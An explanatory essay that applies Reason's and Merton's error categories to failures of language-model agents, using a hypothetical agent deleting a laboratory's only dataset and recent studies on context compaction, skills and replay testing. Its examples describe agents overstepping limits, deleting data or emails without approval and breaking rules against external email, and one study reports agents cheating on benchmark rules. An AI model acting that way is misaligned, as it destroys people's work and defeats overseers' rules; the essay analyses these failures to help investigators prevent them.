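The distinction between slips and mistakes depends on whether the person's actions followed their plan, while Rasmussen's levels classify behaviour by what controlled it. Neither distinction implies the other, but they are easy to confuse because GEMS pairs them so neatly. That pairing is Reason's theory of where errors come from.

| | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
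|---|---|---|---|
| Did the actions follow the plan? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has the person noticed a problem? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| What controls the behaviour? | Stored routines | Stored rules | Reasoning, corrected by feedback |
| Where is the person's attention? | Often on something else | On the problem | On the problem |
| How predictable is the error? | Fairly predictable | Fairly predictable | Less predictable |

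Rule-based mistakes show the difference best. The doctor who treats meningitis as flu has carried out a bad plan, as has someone who reasons wrongly about an unfamiliar disease. But the doctor's error arises more like that of the bus driver in Wales, because both men relied on something that had worked many times before and missed the detail that made this occasion different.

Slips are also easier to discover than mistakes. In Norman's account, a person catches a slip by comparing what happened with what he expected. Someone who unbuckles his watchband when he meant to unbuckle his seat belt can see the error at once. But when someone carries out a mistaken plan, each step goes as expected, so the comparison won't alert him until the outcome is not what he wanted. Reason observes that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, and that even after someone questions a plan, people may disagree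 about whether it was wrong.

Some cases are hard to classify even when the investigator knows what the person was thinking. Norman describes a *mode error* in a text editor that treated typing as either text or commands. A user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode could destroy the whole manuscript. Norman holds that the intention and the typing were both fine, but that the user had misjudged the situation. He classifies the error as a slip, though by Reason's questions it looks like a mistake, since the user did what he planned and the plan was unsuitable.

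The Welsh bus driver's error is similarly hard to classify. Reason counts it as a slip in which habit took over. But if the driver chose the route deliberately and had only forgotten the height of his bus, he carried out an inadequate plan. The classification depends on whether "drive a double-decker safely" or "drive this route" counts as the plan, and Reason's questions don't settle that. In *The role of error in organizing behaviour*, Rasmussen later declined to define error or offer a taxonomy of it, saying that the significance of the concept had changed considerably.

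### Violations

An investigator cannot use Reason's three questions to identify a person who knowingly breaks a rule. A driver who speeds to reach an appointment intends to speed, does so, and usually arrives on time. All three answers are yes, so he has committed a *violation* but no error. An investigator can recognise an error by comparing what happened with the person's own plan and goal, but to recognise a violation, the investigator needs to know the rule and whether the person broke it on purpose.

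At Chernobyl, the disaster that led Reason to add this category, the operators were testing a voltage generator meant as a safety device in case the plant lost power. A slip at the start left the reactor's power too low. Safety procedures prohibited operation below 20% of maximum power, but the operators continued the test even though they could not get back to that level. According to Darby, Reason explained that they did not really understand the physics of the reactor and were determined to finish. An investigator could therefore find a slip, a violation and a poor mental model in the same sequence of events.

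Reason separated violations from errors because they needed a different kind of explanation. A theory of attention and memory can explain why someone presses the wrong button, but not why someone chooses to ignore a procedure they know. To explain that, he had to consider motives, social pressures and institutions, especially how organisations write their rules. People commit some violations as routine shortcuts to save effort and others for excitement. Reason also describes *necessary* violations, which occur when an organisation tightens its rules after each accident until workers find them impractical.

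None of these motives is a wish to cause harm. Breaking a rule brings immediate benefits, such as finishing early, while an accident is unlikely and most violators never have one. Reason therefore doubted that harsher punishment would achieve much. He preferred procedures that are correct, available and workable, and that describe the quickest way of doing the job. Better procedures would do little to stop a physician from misplacing a decimal point.

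Driver surveys provide some evidence that errors and violations are separate kinds of behaviour. In *Errors and violations on the roads*, Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) asked 520 drivers how often they committed various errors and violations. The answers fell into three statistical groups: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age but errors did not, which suggests different causes. In *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995) found consistent results among more than 1,600 drivers. But both surveys relied on drivers' own reports, and people can only report the errors they noticed. The groups also don't match the division between slips and mistakes, so the surveys support keeping violations separate more than they support the rest of Reason's scheme.

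Errors and violations can still be hard to tell apart in practice. Reason lists failure to apply a good rule among the rule-based mistakes, but adds that ignoring a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation. The Clapham technician's habit was a bad rule if he thought it acceptable. If he knew the standard required him to remove the old wires, it was also a violation, even though his work would have looked the same.

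The same pressures can also encourage both. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Reason describes this as an oversight by an overworked and undermanned crew, made worse by strong pressure from management to keep to the docking schedule at Dover. He calls errors and violations with immediate effects *active failures*. He distinguishes them from *latent failures*, earlier decisions or actions whose damage may stay hidden until something else goes wrong. He cites an analysis that identified 387 root causes in 180 significant events at nuclear plants. Operators initiated only about 8% of them, and most of the others came from maintenance work or from decisions by managers and the wider organisation.

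## How the two sets of categories overlap

Much of what Reason sorted into slips, lapses and mistakes would fall under Merton's category of error. Slips belong to Merton's execution phase, and both rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes can occur in appraising the situation, inferring what will happen or choosing what to do.

Reason's categories are still more than a finer version of Merton's, because Merton divided errors by the phase of the action and Reason by what controlled the behaviour. A doctor who takes meningitis for flu because flu is common has misjudged the present situation by applying a familiar rule. A doctor who misinterprets a disease she has never seen has also misjudged the present situation, but through faulty reasoning. Merton would put both errors in the same phase, while Reason would put them at different levels.

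Reason's taxonomy has no separate categories for Merton's other sources. Immediacy of interest and basic values explain why an actor never considered a consequence. Ignorance explains why he couldn't foresee it with what he knew, and public prediction explains how a forecast can change the behaviour it predicted. An investigator using Reason's taxonomy has to classify the resulting failures as mistakes or leave them out.

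### One deletion with nine causes

One way to test this is to vary only the cause of the deletion. In each version below, the agent deletes the same folder and the laboratory loses its only usable copy of the dataset. The labels follow from the definitions, since no published study supplies them. They assume that the investigator knows everything that led to the deletion, which is seldom true in practice.

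| Version | What leads to the deletion | Error category | Merton's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped path | The agent means to delete some temporary files but writes the dataset's path. | Slip | Error, in execution |
| Forgotten warning | The researcher says at the start to leave the dataset alone. The agent plans around it, but has lost the warning by the time it deletes. | Lapse | Error or ignorance |
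| Cache rule | The dataset is in a folder called "cache". The agent knows that programs can normally rebuild such folders, so it deletes this one. | Rule-based mistake | Error, as habit |
| Unfamiliar storage | The agent sees the dataset listed in two places and reasons that there are two copies. One listing is only a pointer to the other. | Knowledge-based mistake | Ignorance or error |
| Corrupt copy | Every available check shows a sound second copy. In fact that copy is corrupt, and no tool on the system can detect it. | None, or knowledge-based mistake | Ignorance, perhaps chance |
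| Disk target | The agent has to free 500 gigabytes by noon and considers only how much space each deletion will free. | Mistake of either kind | Immediacy of interest, or error |
| Duty to erase | A standing instruction requires the agent to erase personal data after six months. The dataset contains names, and the agent erases it without weighing the loss. | None, or rule-based mistake | Basic values |
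| Renamed folders | The agent announces that on Friday it will delete folders named "old", and that this will free enough space. Users rename theirs to save them, so the agent turns to large unopened folders. | None, or knowledge-based mistake | Public prediction |
| Knowing deletion | The instructions forbid deleting research data. The agent recognises the only copy of a dataset and deletes it anyway. | Violation | None |

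Merton's "error" is a possible label in five of the nine versions, and Reason would divide those five among slips, lapses and both kinds of mistake. But the overlap also runs the other way. Some kind of mistake is a possible label in six versions, and those six include all five of Merton's sources. Each scheme therefore has one broad heading that the other divides up. (The versions were chosen for contrast, so these counts say nothing about how often each cause occurs.)

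The forgotten warning is hard to place on Merton's list, which has no category for memory. It counts as ignorance if the warning had dropped out of the agent's context window, and as error if the warning was still there and the agent overlooked it. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason distinguishes cases where people paid too little attention to take something in, cases where they stored it and then lost it, and cases where they couldn't recall it when they needed it.

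An outside observer might call the forgotten warning a violation, since the agent did what the researcher had told it not to do. Massaiu (2006), in *Human error and models of behaviour*, points out that such observers sometimes use "violation" for any departure from a procedure, even by somebody who didn't know the procedure existed. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts only deliberate departures as violations. That narrower definition is more useful here because it separates an agent that has lost an instruction, and needs a reminder, from one that disregards it.

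The case of the renamed folders needs two labels because the announcement explains why the agent ran short of things to delete, but not why it then picked the dataset. Under Reason's scheme, the announcement itself is at most a knowledge-based mistake, on the grounds that the agent had a poor model of how people would react. It may not have been a mistake at all if nobody could reasonably have expected people to rename their folders.

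Real errors are similarly hard to classify. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* used Reason's types and found that some errors fitted more than one. It also added a category for communication errors, which Reason's list lacks.

### Ignorance and knowledge-based mistakes

Merton's "ignorance" and the "knowledge-based" category in human-error taxonomies describe different things, though the labels sound as if they mean the same. Ignorance refers to what an actor didn't know, and "knowledge-based" refers to how the actor reached a decision, by reasoning without a ready rule.

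Suppose the unfamiliar storage system has a manual with a page about pointers. If the agent never saw the page, Merton would classify the failure as ignorance. If the agent read the page but misunderstood it, he would classify the failure as error, because the agent had the information and still misjudged its situation. Reason would classify both as knowledge-based mistakes, because in both cases the agent had to work out how the system behaved.

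Ignorance can also cause a rule-based mistake. If the scaffolding cuts off a warning, the agent may apply its usual rule about cache folders without the one fact that would have shown that the rule didn't hold. This mistake is rule-based because the agent misapplies a good rule rather than reasoning about an unfamiliar situation.

Each label suggests a different remedy. Giving the agent the manual would help if it was ignorant, but not if it had already misread the manual. The knowledge-based label adds that the situation was unfamiliar to the agent, so it might have done better to stop and ask. Reason's impression, in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, is that even the best troubleshooters get it right only about half the time.

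The corrupt copy is harder to classify. It fits Merton's category of ignorance, and perhaps chance, since nobody could have discovered the fault with the equipment available. It also resembles the falling space debris that Reason excluded from error, because it was beyond the agent's control. But the debris interrupted a sound plan, whereas this plan was flawed from the start because it depended on a second copy that was useless.

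One investigator could reasonably say that the agent made no error, and another that it made a knowledge-based mistake because it misunderstood the system. Massaiu's argument that an action is an error only relative to some standard of correct performance can explain the disagreement. The agent failed by the standard "do not lose data" but did well by the standard "check everything you can check".

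"No error" seems the better label if the purpose is to improve the agent, because the agent could not have chosen better with the tools it had. A laboratory trying to prevent the next loss would have to improve the tools. Reason accepts that a failure when no procedure exists can be unlucky as well as mistaken, and that much depends on how much error the situation tolerates.

### Habits and misapplied rules

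Merton's "habit" covers both errors in which a strong habit takes over, which Reason classes as slips, and errors in which someone applies a good rule in the wrong situation, which Reason classes as mistakes. As a rough guide, Reason says people make slips when they know what they are doing and rule-based mistakes when they only think they know.

In the cache version, the agent decides to delete the folder because it believes the contents are disposable. In another version, the researcher asks only for a list of cache folders. The agent plans only to make the list, but goes on to delete the folders because deletion has always come next in similar jobs. Merton would call both versions habit, but Reason would call the deletion in the second a slip because the agent departed from its own plan.

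The difference affects the remedy. If the agent had to compare each command with its plan before running it, it might notice that it had planned only to make a list. The same check wouldn't help in the original version, where the agent planned to delete the cache folder. That agent needs an exception to its rule, such as one based on the kind of files the folder holds.

But the two cases in Merton's broader category can share a cause, which is a change in surroundings. Reason blames such changes for many habit slips, and Merton thought they made habits dangerous. An investigator who suspects that a change in the laboratory's file system caused a run of failures might want to count slips and misapplied rules together.

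The investigator also needs to know which plan to compare the action with. Massaiu complains that definitions of slips and mistakes use "intention" for several things, including a person's overall goal and the plan for reaching it. The agent's overall goal may have been to free space without losing anything valuable, with deleting the cache folder as one step towards it. The agent carried out that step as planned but didn't achieve the goal. So the cache version counts as a mistake only if the investigator judges the result against the overall goal.

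A habit can begin as a violation. British Rail's rule book prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But some couplings were too short to connect unless the wagons were pressed together, so the shunters had to break the rule to do the job. Reason reports that an unacceptable number died each year, trapped between the buffers. He adds that once people have broken a rule out of necessity, they often find the forbidden way easier, and it becomes part of their routine. By then they may no longer be choosing it deliberately. Merton's "habit" would cover the routine at that stage but not the unworkable rule that started it.

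### Immediate interests, duties and violations

Immediacy of interest concerns which consequences the actor considered, while an act is a violation if the actor knowingly broke a rule. A failure can involve either or both.

Reason describes an accident that has happened several times. Two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into the inspection pit and collapses from hydrogen sulphide fumes. The other knows from his training that he should radio for help and stay out, but he jumps in to save his partner and collapses too. He has broken a rule he knew. If he wanted to save his partner so much that he didn't think about the fumes, his action is also a very pure case of Merton's imperious immediacy of interest.

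In the disk-target version, no rule forbids the agent from deleting large folders, so it commits no violation. Reason's scheme can only describe how it arrived at a bad plan. If it followed a routine of deleting the largest folders first, it made a rule-based mistake, and if it worked out a new plan, it made a knowledge-based one. Neither label explains why it ignored everything except disk space, but Merton's category does if the cause was pressure to meet the target rather than neglect.

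Suppose the laboratory does have a rule that the agent must ask before deleting anything over 100 gigabytes. At ten to twelve, the agent deletes the dataset without asking. This is a violation if the agent knew the rule. It also fits Merton's categories if the agent never thought about losing data, but not if it expected the loss and went ahead.

Reason's discussion of Chernobyl and the *Herald of Free Enterprise* leaves open whether the people involved foresaw a catastrophe. He writes that a catastrophe was so rare that it would not have weighed heavily against the immediate goal, then suggests that they may have found it unimaginable and so discounted it altogether. Merton's category applies if they never imagined it, but if they gave it a little weight, they had foreseen it to some extent.

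Neither scheme handles degrees of foresight well. An agent that estimates a 2% chance of a serious loss has anticipated the risk but doesn't expect the loss. An investigator could record which outcome the agent considered and the probability it assigned, instead of having to choose between "anticipated" and "unanticipated".

In the case of the duty to erase, the agent broke no rule, so Reason's classification depends on whether the rule suited the situation. If the laboratory wanted all personal data deleted after six months, the agent complied correctly, and losing the dataset was a consequence of the laboratory's policy. If somebody wrote the rule for mailing lists and never considered research data, the agent made what Reason calls a *mistaken compliance*. In his example, the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the emergency procedure sent workers to the galley, which was in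 the path of a fireball. Most of those who obeyed died, while some divers who went down to the bottom of the platform instead reached a rescue boat.

Merton's "ignorance" explains the deaths of the workers who went to the galley better than his "basic values" does, because they presumably went there thinking it was the safest place. Basic values would fit somebody who follows a rule out of duty, whatever the result. Reason has a similar category for people who recognise that a rule is inappropriate but can't bear to break it. So before choosing Merton's label for the agent, an investigator would want to know whether it treated erasure as a requirement in itself or as a sensible way to protect people's privacy.

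### Harm that somebody foresaw

The social scientist Frank de Zwart argues that replacing Merton's word "unanticipated" with the now more common "unintended" has hidden an important group of outcomes. People often foresee a harm, don't want it, and go ahead anyway. For instance, doctors don't intend a drug's side effects, but they know about them and weigh them against the benefits.

De Zwart sets out the possibilities in a two-by-two table. Filled in with outcomes of the disk clean-up, it looks like this:

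| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The disk has more room. | (Empty) |
| Unintended | The agent knows that the data will be lost and accepts this. | The agent doesn't realise that the data will be lost. |

De Zwart leaves the cell for intended but unanticipated outcomes empty because, in his view, nobody can intend a result without anticipating it. Merton's subject is outcomes that are both unintended and unanticipated. De Zwart calls outcomes that are unintended but anticipated *permitted outcomes*. These need a different explanation, one that covers why the actor thought the harm worth accepting rather than why the actor failed to see it.

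Merton contributed to the confusion by using "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms in his later book *Social Theory and Social Structure*. De Zwart thinks the habit has lasted partly because it benefits both analysts, who look perceptive when they uncover a consequence nobody anticipated, and policymakers, who can avoid blame for harm they supposedly could not have foreseen.

De Zwart mainly objects to the resulting presumption that policymakers didn't foresee the harm. China's one-child policy led many families to ensure they had a son, and by 2010, 118 boys were born for every 100 girls. Scholars have described the imbalance as an unanticipated consequence. De Zwart cites research showing that officials foresaw it, kept it out of public debate and continued with the policy. He doesn't claim that officials always foresee such harm, and he accepts that each case needs its own evidence.

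The knowing deletion is a permitted outcome, because the agent wanted disk space and accepted the loss of the data. Since the agent anticipated the loss, the case falls outside Merton's list. An investigator who insisted on using one of his categories would probably choose ignorance or error, and so describe the agent as less informed than it was. In Reason's scheme, the deletion can count as a violation because the instructions prohibited it.

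Without the prohibition, neither scheme has a label for the failure. Suppose the researcher said only "free some space", and the agent deleted the dataset knowing it was the sole copy. The agent anticipated the loss, so Merton's sources don't apply. It broke no rule, so it committed no violation. Its actions went as planned and achieved its goal, so by Reason's three questions it made no error. Massaiu defines error broadly enough to include this case, as a failure to meet a standard that other people may have set. But his definition would only confirm that something had gone wrong, not explain why the agent considered the dataset worth less than the space.

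This gap matters because the usual repairs would fail. Labeling the data "sole copy" wouldn't help if the agent already had that information, and neither would a check for typing errors. The laboratory would have to tell the agent how much the data is worth or remove its permission to delete it.

An agent's failure also involves more than one actor. The managers who let the agent delete files without approval may have expected it to lose something valuable now and then, and decided that the saving in staff time was worth it. They would then have permitted a loss that the agent did not anticipate. The explanation that the agent didn't realise may be true, but it leaves out the managers' decision, which made the loss likely. De Zwart's criticism applies most directly to the managers, since his cases concern governments and other organisations.

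### What each scheme loses

Using only Merton's list would lose most of the detail about how an action went wrong. Reason retells a story from *The Spectator* of 1711 about a man who took out his watch to check the time, then threw it into the Thames and pocketed a pebble he had picked up. Reason calls this a reversal, in which the actions are right but their objects are swapped. An agent that meant to archive the dataset and delete the temporary files could make the same slip by swapping the two paths. A developer could guard against this by having the agent handle one folder at a time, a fix that Merton's label, "error in execution", would not suggest.

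Merton's list also has no category for the quality of the rules. Reason reports that bad procedures accounted for nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry. Some gave wrong information, some were unworkable and others didn't exist. Suppose an agent has to get approval for every deletion, but nobody is available to give it at night. If the agent deletes something without approval, an investigation should examine the rule as closely as the agent's decision to break it.

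An investigator who used only the error categories would lose the reasons why the agent never considered a consequence. The disk target and the duty to erase can both lead to failures classified as rule-based mistakes, if the agent followed "delete the largest folders first" in one case and "erase personal data after six months" in the other. Merton's labels separate them. In the disk case, the researcher could relax the deadline or add "without losing any research data" to the request. Neither change would save the dataset from an agent following the privacy rule. That rule needs an exception for research data.

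## Whether human-error categories fit a language-model agent

Reason's questions all depend on what someone meant to do. An investigator can ask the author of a spreadsheet which number she meant to type. An agent will also answer such a question, but its answer is newly generated text and may have little to do with what produced the action. The investigator therefore needs something else to use in place of the intention.

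### Three stand-ins for intention

The *user's instruction* is the easiest candidate to find, and nobody can revise it after the failure. Another is the agent's *written plan*, meaning any statement in the trace of what the agent is about to do, whether in its chain of thought, a to-do list or a summary of earlier work. The last is the *disposition that training produced*, meaning what the model tends to do in similar situations. An investigator can estimate a disposition only by running the model repeatedly.

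The choice can change which label a failure gets. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes an agent whose user asks it to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". Partway through the job, a summary replaces the agent's history and gives the next step as sending the list of movies. The agent then sends every title it has found, including some the friend didn't ask for. The labels below apply Reason's definitions to that message.

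| Stand-in for the intention | Did the action follow it? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | No. The friend wanted only some of the titles. | Slip or lapse |
| The plan in the summary | Yes, exactly. | Mistake |
| The model's disposition | It depends on what the model usually does at this point. | Slip if it usually checks the friend's request, rule-based mistake if it usually carries out whatever step a summary lists |

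If we treat the user's instruction as the agent's plan, almost any failure on a sensible request counts as a slip or a lapse, which leaves the category of mistakes nearly empty. If we treat the model's dispositions as the plan instead, a model that reliably deletes the wrong folder is following its plan, so common errors would all count as mistakes and rare ones as slips.

Treating the agent's written plan as its plan and the user's instruction as its goal preserves Reason's distinction best. By that standard, the agent with the movie list made a mistake, because it correctly followed a bad plan. The plan was bad because the summary had left out the friend's condition. That earlier omission looks like a lapse and can be labeled separately.

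Some traces list the agent's commands but contain no plan. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) warns that errors of planning and memory leave few marks in a finished spreadsheet, and the same is true of a bare list of commands. In these cases, labeling the error "undetermined" is better than guessing its category.

### Slips in single steps

*Taxi* (2026) counts small errors by agents looking for security flaws in software. A model scored 11,760 sampled steps for local mistakes, and the researchers' system built categories from the 594 steps with the highest scores. Agents gave a tool the wrong arguments, such as a path that didn't exist, between 7.0 and 19.3 times per 1,000 steps, depending on the model. They repeated a call unchanged, after it had failed or returned an answer, between 2.6 and 11.4 times per 1,000 steps.

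These rates are low, but agents take many steps. At Claude's rate of 8.7 wrong arguments per 1,000 steps, an agent that takes 200 steps has about an 83% chance of making at least one such error, if the errors are independent.

Some of these errors may not be slips. If the agent read the correct path and then miswrote it, the error fits Reason's definition of a slip. But the agent may have guessed the path. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, reports that models tend to invent plausible values when a request omits something a tool requires, instead of asking the user. An agent that invents a path and then uses it has carried out its plan, so the error is what Reason calls a mistake. An investigator can often tell the two apart by checking whether the correct path appears earlier in the trace.

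### Lost instructions

The evidence for lapses is stronger because researchers can remove an instruction and observe the effect. When an agent's history becomes too long, its scaffolding often has a model summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*.

In an experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent waits, but compaction then drops the instruction and describes the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval.

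Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect across seven models. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of routine work and then a request that would break the rule. No agent broke the rule while the full history was visible. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs. On five of the models, a separate model judged whether the rule had survived in the summary. Agents never broke a rule that had survived, but broke 38% of those that had not. (These aren't violations in Reason's sense, since the agent no longer had the rule.)

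Two further tests support the claim that the missing rule caused the failures. With one model, GLM-5.1, Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand and got a 60% failure rate, which returned to zero when he put the rule back. He also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

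When compaction drops information the model later needs, "lapse" fits the resulting error if "agent" means the model together with its scaffolding. The model alone is like a nurse whose handover note omits a dose. She has forgotten nothing, although the ward has lost the information. Merton's "ignorance" therefore describes the model's own error better.

Compaction also loses some kinds of instruction more than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing about 0.9 rules and the tenth about 1.9, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so lost rules were not restored.

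Salle and colleagues also extracted 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Compaction dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also work out from its own files what it is building, but an instruction not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation.

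When a rule is missing from an agent's summary, its absence didn't necessarily cause the failure. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't explain why it started. They suggest that cheating may sometimes cause the omission, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to restate the rule in its summary. An investigator should therefore check whether the rule was lost before the failure began.

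Models can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in the context window. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compared prohibitions with instructions to include something in every reply. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25. It always obeyed the instructions to include something. This may be partly because a required status line appears in each reply and serves as a reminder for the next one, while obeying a prohibition leaves no reminder.

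In Reason's terms, compaction resembles losing stored information, and the fading prohibitions resemble failing to recall it. The distinction helps developers choose a repair, since they can restore a lost instruction after compaction but may need to repeat a neglected one just before the agent acts.

### Familiar answers to altered problems

Researchers can test for rule-based mistakes by taking a familiar problem and changing the detail that justified the familiar answer.

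*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so Friday is just a day and there is no trick. The models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they answered as if there were a trick.

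The errors were also related to what the models had memorised. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the opening of a genuine riddle and asked it to complete the riddle word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This pattern closely matches the errors Reason called "strong but wrong".

Extended reasoning might have helped the models, which answered without it. But an example in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) suggests that reasoning can also hurt. The example changes the puzzle in which the number of rabbit pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence, making the first pair permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays the same. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and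 answered with the Fibonacci sequence.

In *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking usually makes sense for a short trip, but the car has to be at the car wash. The paper attributes the failure to models not using what they know, since they can state that a car wash requires a car. The doctor in Reason's flu example may likewise have known the signs of meningitis but not used them.

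These tests use questions rather than tasks, but agents also receive explicit rules. A *skill* is a stored package of instructions, examples and checklists that an agent can load for a certain type of job. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with different skills or none, with the model and everything else fixed. They attributed a failure to a skill only if the agent failed with that skill but succeeded with no skill or a similar one. They confirmed 125 such failures. The last column below is this report's own sorting by Reason's definitions, not the study's.

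| What went wrong | Cases | Share | Possible error category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did a required part of the task wrongly | 46 | 36.8% | Mostly rule-based mistake |
| It left out a required part | 36 | 28.8% | Rule-based mistake or lapse |
| It put the work in the wrong place | 24 | 19.2% | Mostly rule-based mistake |
| The skill led to a software set-up that failed or differed from the one used for grading | 13 | 10.4% | Rule-based mistake, sometimes from a bad rule |
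| The procedure took too long to finish | 4 | 3.2% | Rule-based mistake |
| The skill didn't suit the task at all | 2 | 1.6% | Rule-based mistake |

Only two failures came from a skill that was wrong for the whole task. In many of the 86 cases where the agent did a required part wrongly, left it out or took too long, the skill covered the right topic, but the agent treated an example or a default as a requirement. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent left the result as a ratio, 100 times too small, while in the comparison run it multiplied by 100. In another case, the skill's example showed how to make some settings adjustable but not the model settings, and the agent left the model settings out.

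The second case shows why omissions are hard to classify. The agent made a rule-based mistake if it copied the example and never planned to include the model settings, but it had a lapse if it planned to include them and then forgot. Dong and colleagues' category of omission covers both.

Luck could also explain some of the differences between paired runs. If an agent passes a task half the time whichever skill it uses, a quarter of comparisons between two single runs will show a failure followed by a success. Dong and colleagues discarded weak and duplicate cases and inspected the rest by hand, which reduced 315 candidates to 125. They used one agent and one model and kept only failures that a skill had caused, so the counts don't measure how common rule-based mistakes are among all agent failures.

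One advantage of skills is that investigators can read the rule the agent followed, which is seldom possible with a person's habits or anything a model learned in training.

### Unfamiliar environments

Knowledge-based mistakes should appear where an agent has no suitable rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games without instructions, so players must work out how each one behaves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two models. A common failure, which ARC Prize calls "true local effect, false world model", was to understand what a single action did but not how the game worked as a whole. This fits Reason's account of reasoning from an incomplete mental model.

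*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) studied an agent that wrote a small program to simulate each game and planned its moves in the simulation. The agent did well in some games and failed almost completely in others. The paper suggests that the agent may have committed too early to a wrong model, then refined that model instead of considering alternatives. The paper proposes, but does not test, a possible fix in which several agents build rival models before one of them acts.

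An agent's scaffolding can also make its failures hard to classify. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from two kinds of scaffolding. The Standard kind carries forward notes that the model selects, while the other preserves the model's reasoning state so that it can reuse earlier work. If a model failed a game with the Standard kind but solved it with the other, the failure might have come from lost information instead of poor reasoning. A researcher who saw only the failure could easily label it a knowledge-based mistake.

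Models can also fall back on familiar patterns in the middle of unfamiliar problems. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive visual puzzles and examined the full reasoning of some open models. In 36 attempts, a model worked out the correct solution and then rejected it. In 89% of these, it based its decision on what the paper calls a hallucinated prior experience, an assumption about how such puzzles usually work that nothing on the screen supported.

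By Reason's definitions, this could be a knowledge-based mistake, because the puzzle was new and the model was reasoning about it, or a rule-based one, because the model based its answer on a rule it had assumed. In GEMS, people turn to reasoning only after they run out of familiar rules. The models in *TuringSpace* returned to a supposed rule after their reasoning had succeeded, so the GEMS order doesn't help much in choosing between the two categories.

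### The replay test

The evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the cause. An investigator with a single failure can run a smaller experiment called a *replay test*. She restores the state recorded before the failure, runs the agent many times from there, and counts how often the failure recurs. The runs differ because models usually generate text with some randomness.

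Suppose she replays the disk-space agent 20 times. If it deletes the dataset once, the failure looks like a variable, slip-like error. If it deletes the dataset 18 times, something about the model or the situation is systematically causing the deletion. The intervals below show the range of underlying deletion rates that are reasonably consistent with each result. They are calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

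| Failures in 20 replays | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |

Twenty replays are enough to distinguish the last two results, but too few to measure the rate of a rare failure. If the true rate is 5%, 20 replays have a 36% chance of showing no failures. Five failures in 100 replays would narrow the interval to between 2% and 11%. The count should exclude the original failure, because the investigator chose the case because of it.

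Even a precise rate can't separate slips from mistakes. Both can be rare or frequent:

| | Rare | Frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The agent plans to delete one folder and occasionally writes the name of another. | The two names are almost identical, and the agent usually confuses them when it writes the command. |
| Mistake | The agent usually asks before deleting a cache folder, but occasionally decides that it needn't. | The agent nearly always assumes that cache folders are disposable. |

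The rate also depends on where the replay starts. Suppose the agent decides in 1 run out of 20 that the dataset is disposable, and usually deletes it after deciding that. Replaying from before the decision might produce 1 deletion in 20 runs, while replaying from just after it might produce 18. The mistake is the same in both cases, so the investigator needs to read the plan in each run to see whether the deletion follows from it. If the agent deletes the dataset after planning to keep it, the error is a slip.

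*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses a form of replay to study compaction. It fixes the task and the decision point, then samples 24 possible next actions from the summary and 24 from the full history, without executing any. The two sets differed most when the agent should have stopped, and in those cases it was more likely to continue acting with the summary. Comparing the sets shows that the summary made a difference, which a failure rate alone would not show.

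Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn repeated runs into a general measure. They divide a model's error into *bias*, the part that is consistent from run to run, and *variance*, the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance

*Incoherence* here means the share of the error that comes from variance. If an agent deletes a dataset with probability *p*, and a deletion is scored as 1 and a safe run as 0, the average squared error is *p*. That error is the sum of a squared bias of *p*² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of 1 − *p*. An agent that deletes the dataset in 5% of runs has an incoherence of 95%, and one that deletes it in 90% of runs has an incoherence of 10%.

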